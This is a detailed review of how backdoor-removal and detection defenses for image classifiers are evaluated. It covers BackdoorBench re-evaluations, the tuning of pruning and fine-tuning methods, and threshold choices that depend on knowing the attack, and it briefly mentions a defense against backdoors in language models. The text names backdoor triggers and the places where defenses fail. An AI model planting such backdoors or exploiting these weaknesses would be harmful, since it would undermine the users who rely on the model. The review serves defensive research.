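Dunnett and colleagues used BackdoorBench to ask whether newer methods for removing backdoors improve on the oldest ones. Nine of the 16 methods they tested mainly prune or filter parts of the network, and the other seven fine-tune it. Their baselines were Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning, which both date back to the 2018 Fine-Pruning paper.

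They combined eight attacks, three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes), four network architectures and three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10%) to create 288 attack scenarios. In each scenario, the defender had the backdoored model and 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. They repeated each test with ten random selections of clean images. They ran 122,236 of the 138,240 experiments in a full set, because Neural Cleanse was too slow for datasets with many classes and the code for I-BAU did not work with one of the networks.

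The study has three measures, all of which should ideally be zero:

- The ASR after the defense.
- The accuracy reduction ratio, which is the share of the model's original clean accuracy that the defense destroys. A fall from 90% to 81% is a reduction of 10%.
- The recovery difference ratio, which compares the original clean accuracy with the repaired model's accuracy on triggered images, scored by their true labels. If the original clean accuracy was 90% and the repaired model classifies 45% of triggered images correctly, the ratio is 50%.

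The recovery measure matters because a low ASR does not show whether the model now classifies triggered inputs correctly. A car that no longer mistakes a stop sign with a sticker for a speed limit sign may still mistake it for a yield sign. Of the methods in the survey, only SAU came from a paper that had tested recovery.

No pruning method beat Fine-Pruning's medians. Some lost little accuracy but left more of the attack working. Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU had both a lower median ASR and better recovery than plain fine-tuning, but both lost more clean accuracy. The table compares each method with the baseline for its type and shows whose code Dunnett and colleagues used.

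| Method | Baseline | Code | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP, BNP, CLP, NPD | Fine-Pruning | BackdoorBench | Roughly equal |
| Neural Cleanse | Fine-Pruning | BackdoorBench | Higher ASR and worse recovery (CIFAR-10 only) |
| AWM, RNP | Fine-Pruning | Inventors | Little accuracy lost, but high ASR and poor recovery |
| MM-BD | Fine-Pruning | Inventors | High ASR and poor recovery |
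| FT-SAM, SAU | Plain fine-tuning | BackdoorBench | Lower ASR and better recovery, more accuracy lost |
| NAD | Plain fine-tuning | BackdoorBench | Roughly equal |
| PBE | Plain fine-tuning | Inventors | Similar ASR and recovery, more accuracy lost |
| FST | Plain fine-tuning | Inventors | Slightly lower ASR and less accuracy lost, worse recovery |
| I-BAU | Plain fine-tuning | BackdoorBench | Worse on all three measures |

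FT-SAM searches for weights that still perform well on clean images when changed slightly, based on the hypothesis that plain fine-tuning stays stuck near the backdoored solution. SAU searches for small image changes that make both the original model and the partly repaired one give the same wrong answer. It then trains the model not to respond to these changes, which serve as stand-ins for the trigger.

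Dunnett and colleagues conclude that the overall improvement since 2018 "is less substantial than claimed in most works". For example, AWM and RNP were designed to improve on ANP, but ANP consistently did better than both in these tests.

These results do not mean that Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning work well. Fine-Pruning had a low median ASR but failed badly in many individual cases, as did several competing defenses. The FST and FT-SAM papers had both found plain fine-tuning largely ineffective. That is compatible with the new results, because even a weak baseline is hard to beat when the newer methods often fail too.

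Many of the tests were also harder than those in the original papers. With two images per class, a defender on CIFAR-10 has 20 images, while Wang, Hong and colleagues gave their defenses 2,500 and describe 5,000 as usual. Scarce clean data affected fine-tuning methods most. FT-SAM, NAD and PBE lost much more accuracy and recovered fewer triggered images, probably because they overfitted to the few examples they had. Most pruning methods changed less. A developer whose defense needs thousands of clean images could fairly object that the medians combine results from its intended use with results from settings it was never meant for, although defenders with only a few clean images also need a defense that works.

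Wu and colleagues found that most defenses easily remove BadNets. Dunnett and colleagues used the same toolkit, but their ASR against BadNets varied greatly for most of the methods they examined closely, except FT-SAM and SAU. The amount of clean data may also explain this disagreement, since on CIFAR-10 Wu and colleagues gave defenders 250 images per class and Dunnett and colleagues never gave them more than 100. Both studies found that Blended, despite its age, is still among the hardest attacks to remove.

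The source of the code may have affected the ranking. Four of the five pruning methods that Dunnett and colleagues took from BackdoorBench did about as well as Fine-Pruning, but none of the three they adapted from the inventors' own code did. The numbers are small and the three may be worse methods, but we would also expect this result if a method does best in software where someone has already checked and adjusted it.

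FT-SAM and SAU may have had a similar advantage. Two of BackdoorBench's developers, Baoyuan Wu and Shaokui Wei, are among the inventors of both methods. Dunnett and colleagues ran the two methods with BackdoorBench's default settings and used its configurations for the networks and attacks. If the inventors chose those defaults on similar models, FT-SAM and SAU were the only fine-tuning methods tested on models like the ones they were tuned on. This can't be the whole explanation, because NPD comes from the same group and did not beat Fine-Pruning. Repeating the study on victim models from another source would help settle whether the two methods had this advantage.

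### Later re-evaluations

The 2025 study by Abad and colleagues does not test the main result, because it includes neither Fine-Pruning nor plain fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5%, it found that NAD had lower ASR and higher clean accuracy than I-BAU, which fits how Dunnett and colleagues ranked the two. At rates of 0.5% and 1%, I-BAU had the lower ASR, but NAD kept far more clean accuracy.

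Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, question how such studies measure the damage a defense does. In one of their tests on CIFAR-100, a recent method, D3, reduced the ASR to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.7 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions. With 100 classes of equal size, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, and small gains in other classes can easily hide it.

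Song and colleagues repeatedly saw large accuracy losses in single classes across different attacks, defenses, datasets and networks. The affected classes varied and were not limited to the attacker's target. Two defenses with the same accuracy reduction ratio may therefore harm a given class by quite different amounts, so some of the methods that Dunnett and colleagues found roughly equal may not be equal for a user who cares about that class.

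Song and colleagues also cite Wei and colleagues, who found that how well backdoor removal methods work can depend heavily on where the defender's clean data comes from. This is another way a baseline can be inconsistent, because two papers can use the same number of clean images but take them from sources that help a defense to different degrees.

### The dispute over default settings

Dunnett and colleagues, like Abad and colleagues, ran older defenses with default settings. Abad and colleagues consider this the only fair option. They point out that most defense papers use settings found by experiment and give no clear procedure for choosing them in a new situation, so a user has little basis for choosing others.

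Dunnett and colleagues add a stronger reason. People ordinarily choose machine learning settings by testing them on held-out data, but a backdoor defender has no triggered images and so cannot measure the ASR or the recovery. The defender can measure only clean accuracy, and holding out images to do so leaves fewer for the defense. If a re-evaluator tuned each defense until its ASR was low, the results would be those of a defender who already knows the attack.

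The best argument against using default settings is that they can make a defense look worse than a reasonable user would find it, as Abad and colleagues concede about their own study. This probably happened to I-BAU, which kept less than half of the original accuracy on CIFAR-100 across their four large networks. Wang, Hong and colleagues had already found that I-BAU's defaults did not suit a larger network, so some of the loss may come from the learning rates rather than the method's central idea. But better settings do not make every method work, since their attempts with I-BAU and ANP on ImageNet photographs failed.

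A default doesn't always exist, either. Dunnett and colleagues ran FST with a weight of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 on GTSRB and 0.001 on Tiny ImageNet, but ran ANP with 0.2 on all three. Wang, Hong and colleagues had tuned ANP's weight and found that 0.2 was best on CIFAR-10 but 0.1 was better on GTSRB. Both methods ran "with defaults", but only FST's settings were adapted to each dataset. A defender with a fourth dataset would not know which of FST's three values to use.

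Researchers can also disagree about whether a defense's default settings are meant for clean data, poisoned data or both. Li and colleagues reported that ABL does little harm when the training data contains no poison. Wang, Hong and colleagues repeated this test on CIFAR-10 with the settings published for poisoned data, and accuracy fell from 89.8% with normal training to 72.7%. They suspect that Li and colleagues used different settings for clean and poisoned data. They argue that the same settings should apply to both, because a defender doesn't know which kind of data they have. Accuracy drops because ABL always flags some examples and unlearns them, and on clean data all of these are good examples.

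Re-evaluators could compromise by adjusting a defense using only information available to a defender. When NAD reduced a network to 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, any user would have noticed and tried a lower learning rate, so keeping the default was stricter than real use. But the setting that best preserves clean accuracy often changes the model least, so it may leave the backdoor in place. Re-evaluators would need to fix a selection rule in advance, such as using the strongest setting that lowers clean accuracy by no more than a few points.

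For papers that introduce a new defense, Abad and colleagues recommend either using defaults for every method, including the new one, or giving each method the same tuning effort. Using defaults still favors the new defense if its inventors chose its defaults on the victim models they use for the comparison. Equal effort is fairer but hard to define. Wang, Hong and colleagues tried 15 hyperparameter combinations for I-BAU, five values for ANP and none for ABL or NAD, and they had a reasonable argument for each choice.

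## How much results depend on the defense's own settings

Wang, Hong and colleagues did not tune ABL, which was fair only if other settings would hardly have changed its results. A defense's sensitivity to a setting is how much the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy change when the user changes that setting but keeps everything else the same, including the victim model and the clean images.

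Results also vary between runs at a single setting. If the ASR has a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a gap of 15 points between two settings may be due to chance. Results at a single setting also vary between attacks, as when ABL finds the poison in one attack and misses it in another. A user can't tell from such a failure whether a different setting would have helped.

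Researchers measure sensitivity with a sweep, in which they apply the defense to the same victim model at a series of values of one setting. The most useful result is the window, the values that remove the backdoor and keep clean accuracy acceptable. A rough guess is enough when the window is wide, but a defender needs luck to hit a narrow one, because nobody can measure the ASR without the trigger. Some sweeps have no window, which means that tuning this setting alone could not have made the defense work.

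### Pruning cutoffs

Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) is a simple example because it has only one setting and needs no data. Each layer of a convolutional network has many channels, which respond to different features of the image. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that a channel involved in a backdoor must turn a small trigger into a large effect. CLP therefore deletes channels that could react too strongly to small changes in the input.

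The Lipschitz constant of a channel is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input that caused it. Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound on it, which is the product of two factors. The first is the spectral norm of the channel's own weights, roughly the most that these weights can stretch an input. The second depends only on the earlier layers, so it is the same for every channel in a layer and CLP can ignore it. CLP computes the first factor for each channel in the layer, takes the mean *μ* and standard deviation *s* of these numbers, and deletes every channel whose number exceeds

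*μ* + *u* × *s*.

The user chooses *u*, and Zheng and colleagues describe CLP as robust to this choice. A relative cutoff has an advantage over a fixed one. Doubling all of a layer's weights also doubles its norms and their mean and standard deviation, so the same *u* deletes the same channels.

Equal steps in *u* delete different numbers of channels. If the norms in a layer of 512 channels followed a normal distribution, a *u* of 3 would delete about one channel, a *u* of 2 about 12, and a *u* of 1 about 81. The setting would therefore seem to matter a great deal to someone who tried values between 0 and 2, but hardly at all to someone who tried only values above 3.

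The backdoor channels also raise the cutoff, because they increase the mean and standard deviation of their own layer. Suppose a layer has 64 channels, and the *m* backdoor channels share one high norm while the rest share one low norm. Each backdoor channel then lies √((64 − *m*)/*m*) standard deviations above the mean, however high its norm is. This distance is 3.1 for six backdoor channels and 2.9 for seven, so with *u* set to 3, CLP would delete all six but none of the seven.

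Real layers are less regular, but the right *u* still depends on how many channels carry the backdoor, which the defender does not know. Wu and colleagues found that the ASR after CLP mostly rises with the poisoning rate, and they think this is because heavier poisoning involves more neurons. Qiu and colleagues suspected the opposite when they tested ABS, so the explanation is unsettled.

Dunnett and colleagues also object that in the plots Zheng and colleagues published, most channels react to the trigger at least a little, and the channels do not form two separate groups. Without a gap, any cutoff will probably spare some channels that help the backdoor or delete some that the model needs.

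Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) has more settings. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, noticed that backdoored networks break down easily when someone slightly changes their neurons in the most harmful way. The networks then tend to output the attacker's target class even without the trigger. ANP multiplies each neuron's weights by a mask value between 0 and 1, which starts at 1, and adjusts the masks to minimize

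*α* × (loss on clean images) + (1 − *α*) × (loss on clean images under the worst small change).

ANP limits the worst-case change to each neuron's weights and bias to a fraction *ε* of their values. Neurons that make the network fragile get low mask values, and at the end ANP deletes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold. The user has to choose *α*, *ε*, the threshold and a learning rate. A higher *α* favors protecting clean accuracy over removing the backdoor. The threshold hardly matters if the final masks lie close to 0 or 1, but if they are spread out, every small increase in the threshold deletes more neurons.

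Using only 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, Wu and Wang's Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) cut the success rate of all six attack variants they tested to below 4%, with an average accuracy loss of 1.5 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues, who proposed a competing defense, object that ANP needs careful tuning. Checking this thoroughly is laborious because five values for each of ANP's three main settings give 125 combinations. A researcher who varies one setting at a time tests only 13 of them.

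### Why pruning tends to have a cliff

The sudden drop in attack success rate (ASR) that *Fine-Pruning* reported can appear even if each neuron contributes only a little, because ASR measures how often the target class scores highest, not by what margin.

Suppose ten channels each add one point to the target class's score when the trigger is present. Without those points, the correct class would lead by five to seven points, depending on the image, with all leads in that range equally common. Deleting three channels leaves the ASR at 100%, because the remaining channels still add seven points. Deleting a fourth lowers it to 50%, and deleting a fifth lowers it to 0%.

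The pruning method's ranking of channels can make the attack success rate (ASR) drop more sharply. If the backdoor channels have similar scores, they are close together in the ranking, and a slightly different cutoff removes several at once. If they are scattered through the ranking, or if the correct class's lead varies more between images, the ASR falls more gradually.

In *Fine-Pruning*'s own networks, pruning stopped the attack before clean accuracy had fallen far. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) tested pruning against its own attack and found that no pruning level stopped the attack while keeping accuracy high. As more neurons were pruned, accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) both stayed high over a wide range and then dropped sharply together.

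Results sometimes change gradually as more of a model is pruned, with no sudden drop at any cutoff. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tests fine-pruning on a backdoored model that generates molecules. The ASR was 95% with 10% of the model pruned, 67% with 20% and 54% with 30%. Going from 20% to 30% also reduced the share of valid molecules from 97% to 86%. A user of this model would not find a cutoff that removes the backdoor without making too many of the molecules invalid.

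With a good enough ranking of neurons, a workable cutoff may exist for many attacks. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) ranked neurons by how much their activity changes when the trigger is added to an image, and found a cutoff that gave high accuracy and a low ASR for each of ten existing attacks. A defender cannot compute this ranking without the trigger. CLP ranks by norms instead, which Zheng and colleagues chose because they correlate strongly with the activity changes in a network backdoored with BadNets.

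A sweep can also show that a defense's failure is not due to its setting. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, tested CLP against their own attack on a model that learns from unlabeled images. With *u* at 4, CLP lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 85.1% but the ASR only from 90.3% to 87.6%. They then varied *u* from 0 to 5.5 and found that the ASR stayed high for most values that kept accuracy above 80%. A poor choice of *u* therefore probably doesn't explain the failure, though it might matter that CLP was designed for models trained with labels.

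### Distillation weights

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) makes the victim model imitate the attention maps of its fine-tuned teacher. NAD computes a layer's map by adding up, at every position in the image, a power of the absolute activations of all channels. It scales each map to length one and measures the distance between the victim's map and the teacher's. Training minimizes

classification loss + *λ* × attention distance,

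where the attention distance is a sum over layers, averaged over the clean images.

With *λ* at zero, the defense is plain fine-tuning. As *λ* grows, the correct labels count for less. The maps record where a layer responds but not which class is right, so training with a very high *λ* does little to keep the model's answers correct. A high *λ* also works only if the teacher is better than the victim. Dunnett and colleagues point out that if fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from the teacher, it is unclear what the victim gains by copying it.

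The same *λ* can also have different effects on different victim models. Suppose one model has a classification loss of 0.02 on the clean images and another has a loss of 0.2. If their attention distances are equal, the distance counts ten times as much relative to the classification loss in the first model.

In other defenses, the right setting also depends on the size of the network. AWM, a pruning method related to ANP, has three coefficients, one of which multiplies the sum of all mask values. Dunnett and colleagues note that AWM does not divide this sum by the number of masks. A network with ten times as many neurons therefore starts with a penalty ten times as large, so a coefficient that suits a small network may prune a large one too heavily.

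They make the same criticism of FST, whose penalty compares the old and new weights of the final layer without adjusting for that layer's size. The final layer grows with the number of classes, which may partly explain why the penalty's weight was smaller for Tiny ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. Layer size cannot explain the whole difference, because Tiny ImageNet has 20 times as many classes but the penalty's weight was 200 times smaller.

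### Learning rates

Each fine-tuning step changes a weight by the learning rate times the gradient. A higher rate moves the model further from its backdoored state, but it also disturbs weights that the model needs for ordinary images, and a small clean dataset may not be enough to repair them. The number of steps has a similar effect, so a paper that gives the learning rate without the number of steps has not fully described the procedure.

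Wu and Wang ran plain fine-tuning at two learning rates in the experiments with 500 clean images. The six attacks in the table include two versions of the input-aware attack, which creates a different trigger for each image, and SIG, which overlays a faint wave pattern. All numbers are averages over five runs.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR, rate 0.01 | ASR, rate 0.02 | Clean accuracy, rate 0.01 | Clean accuracy, rate 0.02 |
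|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 11.7% | 3.0% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| Blended | 100.0% | 47.2% | 10.2% | 92.1% | 89.0% |
| Input-aware, one target | 98.5% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| Input-aware, all targets | 92.9% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 89.1% | 83.8% |
| Clean-label | 99.9% | 12.5% | 1.2% | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| SIG | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 88.6% |

Doubling the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the ASR of Blended by 37 points but did nothing useful against SIG or the input-aware attacks, where the lower rate had already worked. It also reduced accuracy by a further 2.6 to 5.3 points, depending on the attack. A defender would therefore choose 0.01 if they knew the attack was SIG, but 0.02 if they feared Blended. A sweep against SIG alone would have made the ASR after plain fine-tuning look insensitive to the learning rate.

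The choice of rate also affects how much better ANP looks than fine-tuning. ANP reduced the average ASR by 11 points more than fine-tuning at 0.01, but by only 2 points more than fine-tuning at 0.02. It lost less accuracy than fine-tuning at either rate, and the difference was much larger at 0.02. Wu and Wang published both results. If they had published only one, ANP's main advantage would have seemed to be removing backdoors (at 0.01) or preserving accuracy (at 0.02).

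### BackdoorBench's sweeps

Wu and colleagues used BackdoorBench to vary one important setting in each of several defenses. They tested every defense under the same conditions, against BadNets and Blended on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-type network and a 5% poisoning rate.

The pruning settings of ANP, CLP and EP, which selects neurons by the distribution of their activations, very strongly affected both ASR and clean accuracy. Changing NAD's weight improved one at the expense of the other, as the two parts of its loss would suggest. Changing the tested settings of ABL and I-BAU made little difference. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the way both methods make the model unlearn examples that the defense has identified or reconstructed as poisoned.

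The result for CLP contradicts its inventors' description of it as robust. The two teams may have tried different ranges of *u*, or their victim models may have had different numbers of backdoor channels. Either difference would be enough to produce opposite conclusions from correct experiments. Rivalry is an unlikely explanation, because members of both teams worked at the same school of data science in Shenzhen.

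The flat curves for ABL and I-BAU are weaker evidence than they seem, because each covers one setting on one network. ABL is sensitive to how much data it isolates, and I-BAU needed new learning rates on a larger network. A curve can also be flat because a defense fails at every value. If ABL isolates only clean images, changing how strongly the model unlearns them will not remove the backdoor.

High sensitivity can be useful, because a setting gives the user control only if changing it affects the results. NAD's weight, for example, lets a user decide how much accuracy to risk, but the user can see only the loss in accuracy and not the drop in ASR.

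Wu and colleagues conclude that most attack and defense methods are sensitive to a few critical settings. BackdoorBench leaves out methods with too many settings, so methods across the field may be more sensitive than these sweeps suggest.

### What defense papers publish about their settings

Dunnett and colleagues checked whether the papers behind 18 mitigation methods analyzed sensitivity. By their count, 12 of the methods have at least one weight or cutoff for the defender to choose. Eight of those 12 came with some analysis of how the choice affects results. The other four had none:

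- Neural Cleanse, with one weight.
- MESA, with one weight, which trains a generator to imitate the trigger.
- NPD, with three weights.
- SAU, with three weights.

SAU was one of the two most successful fine-tuning methods in their experiments, and it performed consistently across four network architectures with default settings. This is encouraging, but it does not show how SAU would perform if a user changed any of the three weights.

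The count also leaves out many settings. Fine-Pruning and I-BAU both count as having none, but with Fine-Pruning the defender must decide how much accuracy to give up before pruning stops, and I-BAU has two learning rates to set. RNP needs a pruning threshold or a fixed share of neurons to prune. The six methods with a count of zero therefore still have settings, and the count does not show whether their papers analyzed them.

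Dunnett and colleagues consider sensitivity to settings a major reason most methods performed so unevenly in their tests. This is plausible, but their experiments cannot confirm it because they did not try different settings of a defense on the same dataset. Some of the unevenness might remain even with the best settings.

Published sweeps vary in how much they test. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) presents a defense for models that learn tasks one after another. The paper sweeps two settings, a threshold for filtering out poisoned examples and the length of a warm-up phase. Clean accuracy varied by about two points and the ASR stayed below 1% for most values, so the paper concludes that the defense is not overly sensitive. But the sweep covered only CIFAR-10 and BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate, and Blended would have been a harder test.

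*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) tests its settings more broadly. This defense for language models sorts attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, into safe and suspicious groups and trains each group at a different learning rate. The paper varies both rates together, which can reveal interactions that varying only one would miss. It also tests a range of sorting thresholds against several attacks and finds that the attack success rate falls steadily as the threshold rises.

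### A score for consistency across datasets

Abad and colleagues wanted a single number for how well a defense's default settings carry over to new datasets. Their Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS) compares the ASRs that a defense leaves on different datasets when the attack, network and poisoning rate stay the same. For one such experiment on *n* datasets, with ASRs *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and mean *ā*, they compute

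(|*a*₁ − *ā*| + … + |*a*ₙ − *ā*|) / *n*

and then average the results over all experiments. A lower score means a more consistent ASR.

Suppose a defense leaves ASRs of 5%, 60% and 100% on three datasets. The mean is 55%, the distances from it are 50, 5 and 45 points, and the score is the average of those distances, 33.3. The highest possible score with three datasets is 44.4, which a defense gets if it works perfectly on one or two of them and fails completely on the rest. A score of 33.3 is therefore worse than it would be if the maximum were 100.

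Abad and colleagues use the scores to argue for defenses that are less sensitive to their settings. MADS does not measure this sensitivity directly, because the settings stay fixed. A defense that fails on ImageNet-1K at every possible setting gets the same high score as one that only needed a different learning rate. Distinguishing the two would require a sweep of the settings on each dataset.

A defense can also be consistent without working. The score is zero for a defense that leaves every attack at 100% success on every dataset, for one that damages every model so badly that it never outputs the target class, and for a perfect defense. Because the formula ignores clean accuracy, readers cannot tell the three apart from the score.

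The three defenses in the study with scores near zero were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. The first two destroyed most of the networks' accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB did not finish on that dataset, so its score reflects only the two easier ones. Abad and colleagues point out these failures, but a reader who saw only the scores would have picked these three defenses.

A defense can also get a worse (higher) score because an attack is weak. AdvDoor and Narcissus barely worked on MNIST and ImageNet-1K even with no defense, so including them would raise the score of any method that has no effect on them. An undefended model with ASRs of 5%, 90% and 0% on the three datasets would score 38.9, even though it has no defense settings.

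## Settings and thresholds chosen with knowledge of the attack

When a defense is sensitive to a setting, its published results depend on how somebody chose the value. Researchers who test a defense have usually planted the backdoor themselves, so they have the trigger and can see the attack success rate (ASR) at every value they try. People who use the defense later cannot. The argument against choosing settings by their ASR has four steps:

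1. A real defender has no inputs that contain the trigger.
2. Without such inputs, the defender cannot measure the ASR.
3. The defender therefore cannot search for the setting with the lowest ASR.
4. If a paper chose its settings that way, the ASR it reports is a best case, and a user will probably get a higher one.

The first three steps are one reason Dunnett and colleagues consider it impractical for defenders to tune settings on held-out data. They add that users don't know the ASR even after running the defense, so someone whose model still has an ASR of 80% gets no warning. They therefore consider a method risky to use if its ASR varies widely between situations.

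The fourth step applies only to papers whose settings were chosen by attack success rate (ASR). A team that fixes one setting before testing any attack doesn't gain the advantage of choosing this way. Readers often can't tell which approach a team took, because teams rarely explain how they chose their settings.

### Stand-ins for the trigger

Some defenders do have triggered inputs. Someone cleaning a poisoned training set has triggered images but does not know which ones they are. A defender may also discover a triggered input while a model is in use. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) mentions a tool that traces poisoned training data from a single such input. A defender with a few dozen known triggered inputs could roughly estimate the attack success rate (ASR).

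Eight of the 18 mitigation methods that Dunnett and colleagues surveyed search for an image change that acts like the trigger, then use it to repair the model. A defender using one of these methods could estimate the attack success rate (ASR) by measuring how often the change makes the model predict the suspected target class.

The estimate is reliable only if the substitute behaves like the real trigger. PBE relies on the observation that image changes designed to cause any error tend to make a backdoored model predict the attacker's target class. But in its inventors' own plot, at most 61% of the altered images ended up in that class. The estimate is also circular, because the repair trains the model to unlearn the substitute. If the substitute works on 95% of images before the repair and on 2% afterward, the defender knows only that this training succeeded, and the real trigger may still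 work. Researchers have both triggers, so they could easily check how closely the two success rates agree.

A defender can also choose settings by testing them on a similar model in which the defender has planted a backdoor. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* on TeCo, their method for checking inputs while a model is in use. TeCo damages an incoming image in 15 ways, such as noise, blur and fog, at five increasing strengths. For each kind of damage, it records the strength at which the model's prediction first changes. These 15 numbers tend to be similar for an ordinary image but vary more for a triggered one, because a trigger may still work after some kinds of damage and not others. TeCo flags the image if their standard deviation exceeds a threshold.

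Liu and colleagues chose TeCo's threshold on a CIFAR-10 model backdoored with BadNets and applied it to models backdoored with six other attacks. On average, TeCo classified 89.7% of the images correctly as triggered or clean. With the best threshold for each attack, it would have reached about 92%, so knowing the attack would have raised accuracy by only two or three points. Choosing the threshold on a model backdoored with Blended instead gave almost the same result.

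This is good news for defenders, but the test covered only one network, one dataset and one poisoning rate (10%). The choice of practice attack can matter more for other defenses. With plain fine-tuning, for example, a learning rate chosen against SIG could be too low to work against Blended.

### How luck lowers the best result

Choosing the setting with the lowest measured ASR makes a defense look better than it is, even when all the settings are equally good. Suppose a team tries ten settings and runs each one once. Every setting has a true average ASR of 30%, and single runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. The lowest of ten independent runs will on average be 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, at an ASR of about 15%. A user who adopts that setting will still get 30% on average.

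The expected lowest ASR is 18% with five settings and 5% with a hundred. Readers therefore need a paper to report how many settings the team tried before they can interpret the ASR.

The effect is smaller if the team must choose one setting for several attacks. With nine attacks whose results vary independently, the average ASR has a standard deviation of only 3.3 points, and the lowest of ten averages is about 25%. If the team picks the best setting separately for each attack, the average drops back to 15%.

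Settings also differ in quality, so a low attack success rate (ASR) usually reflects both a good setting and luck. Rerunning the chosen setting on newly trained victim models removes the luck but not the advantage of having seen the ASR, because the best setting against the Blended attack may still be a poor choice for a user who faces another attack.

### What testers know about the attack

A test can also favor a defense by revealing smaller details of the attack, such as the poisoning rate. Spectral Signatures, for example, assumes an upper bound on the number of poisoned images and deletes 1.5 times that many from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class is the target.

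If CIFAR-10 contains 500 poisoned images in the class "bird" and the defender assumes a bound of exactly 500, the method deletes 750 images per class, or 7,500 of the 50,000 training images, and at least 7,000 of these are clean. With a bound of 100, it deletes 150 per class, so at least 350 poisoned images remain. With a bound of 2,000, it deletes 60% of the training set. A test that always sets the bound to the true number shows the defense at its best, and a user with only a vague idea of the poisoning rate will do worse.

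Meta-Sift needs the poisoning rate only for some purposes. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, found that it worked well when they used it to select a small share of the clean images, but did worse when they used it to select 80% to 100% of them. Someone who wants to find all the poison would need to select that many, and so has to know roughly how much poison there is.

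Some defenses also have the advantage of knowing the target class. MESA and BAERASER, which train a generator to imitate the trigger, must be given the target class and the trigger's position and approximate size. Dunnett and colleagues left both methods out of their experiments because the other methods work without this information. NPD guesses the target by taking the class that the model ranks second for each image, but its developers did not measure how often this guess is right. Neural Cleanse searches every class, so it does not have to guess.

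Methods that search for a substitute trigger must also limit its size, and the way they measure size favors certain triggers. Some use the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. Others use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a 32×32 grayscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, a patch that changes 16 pixels by 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 16 and an ℓ2 norm of 4. A faint pattern that changes all 1,024 pixels by 0.1 has an ℓ1 norm of 102 but an ℓ2 norm of only 3.2. An ℓ1 limit of 20 therefore allows the patch and rules out the pattern, while an ℓ2 limit of 5 allows both.

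Dunnett and colleagues found that the ℓ1 norm didn't clearly help against patch-like triggers, although someone who knew that the attacker had used a patch would presumably choose it. They also found that the ℓ2 norm didn't guarantee success against faint triggers. Knowing the trigger's shape may therefore help less than one would expect. Their evidence on the ℓ1 norm is limited, though, because Neural Cleanse was the only method that used it once MESA and BAERASER were excluded, and they ran Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10.

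Testers even know whether the model has a backdoor. When Liu and colleagues took a TeCo threshold from a backdoored traffic-sign model and applied it to a clean one, TeCo flagged about 55% of clean images. They suggest using this to diagnose models, since a high false-alarm rate on clean images would indicate that the model has no backdoor. But a user who installed TeCo with that threshold on a clean model as a precaution would lose more than half of the legitimate inputs.

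### Ways to set a threshold

Most detection methods score each input or training example and need a threshold to decide which scores are suspicious. Pal and colleagues list how 13 methods for sorting training data choose this threshold. Five, including ABL, use a rule of thumb. Spectral Signatures and a related method, SPECTRE, use 1.5 times the assumed bound, and Meta-Sift needs a manual choice based on the poisoning rate. STRIP and one other method estimate the threshold from clean data. Only two methods, including Pal and colleagues' own, set it automatically.

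The list gives no threshold for the last method, SCAn, because SCAn uses a statistical test to decide whether a class contains one group of images or two. Guo, Tondi and Barni point out that such a test also needs a cutoff, and they had to set one to run it. A method can therefore appear to have no threshold when the threshold is set in a different step.

Liu and colleagues tried several ways of setting TeCo's threshold on five datasets. The table gives TeCo's average accuracy. The first row comes from their F1 scores, which match the accuracy wherever they report both.

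| Threshold | What the user needs | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value for each attack | Labeled triggered images from that attack | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Average score of 50 clean images | 50 clean images | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Average of the best values for all tested attacks | Labeled triggered images from every attack | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| Fixed at 1 | No data | 79.2% | 78.7% |

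The F1 scores in the main results use the best threshold for each attack, which no user could find. Using fifty clean images to set the threshold recovers most of the difference. This also did better than averaging the best thresholds for all the attacks, probably because the clean images show how the particular model behaves.

Only the fixed threshold fits TeCo's main selling point, which is that it needs no extra data. Liu and colleagues argue that 1 is an easy choice because a standard deviation is never negative, but this would justify 0.5 equally well. They tested 0, 0.5 and 1 and published all the results, in which 1 had the highest average by a small margin. On Tiny ImageNet, however, a threshold of 0.5 classified 79% of images correctly with a convolutional network, compared with 65% for a threshold of 1. On traffic signs the order was reversed, with 78% for 0.5 and 92% for 1. The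 supposedly data-free value of 1 therefore looks good partly because Liu and colleagues could compare it with the alternatives on test results.

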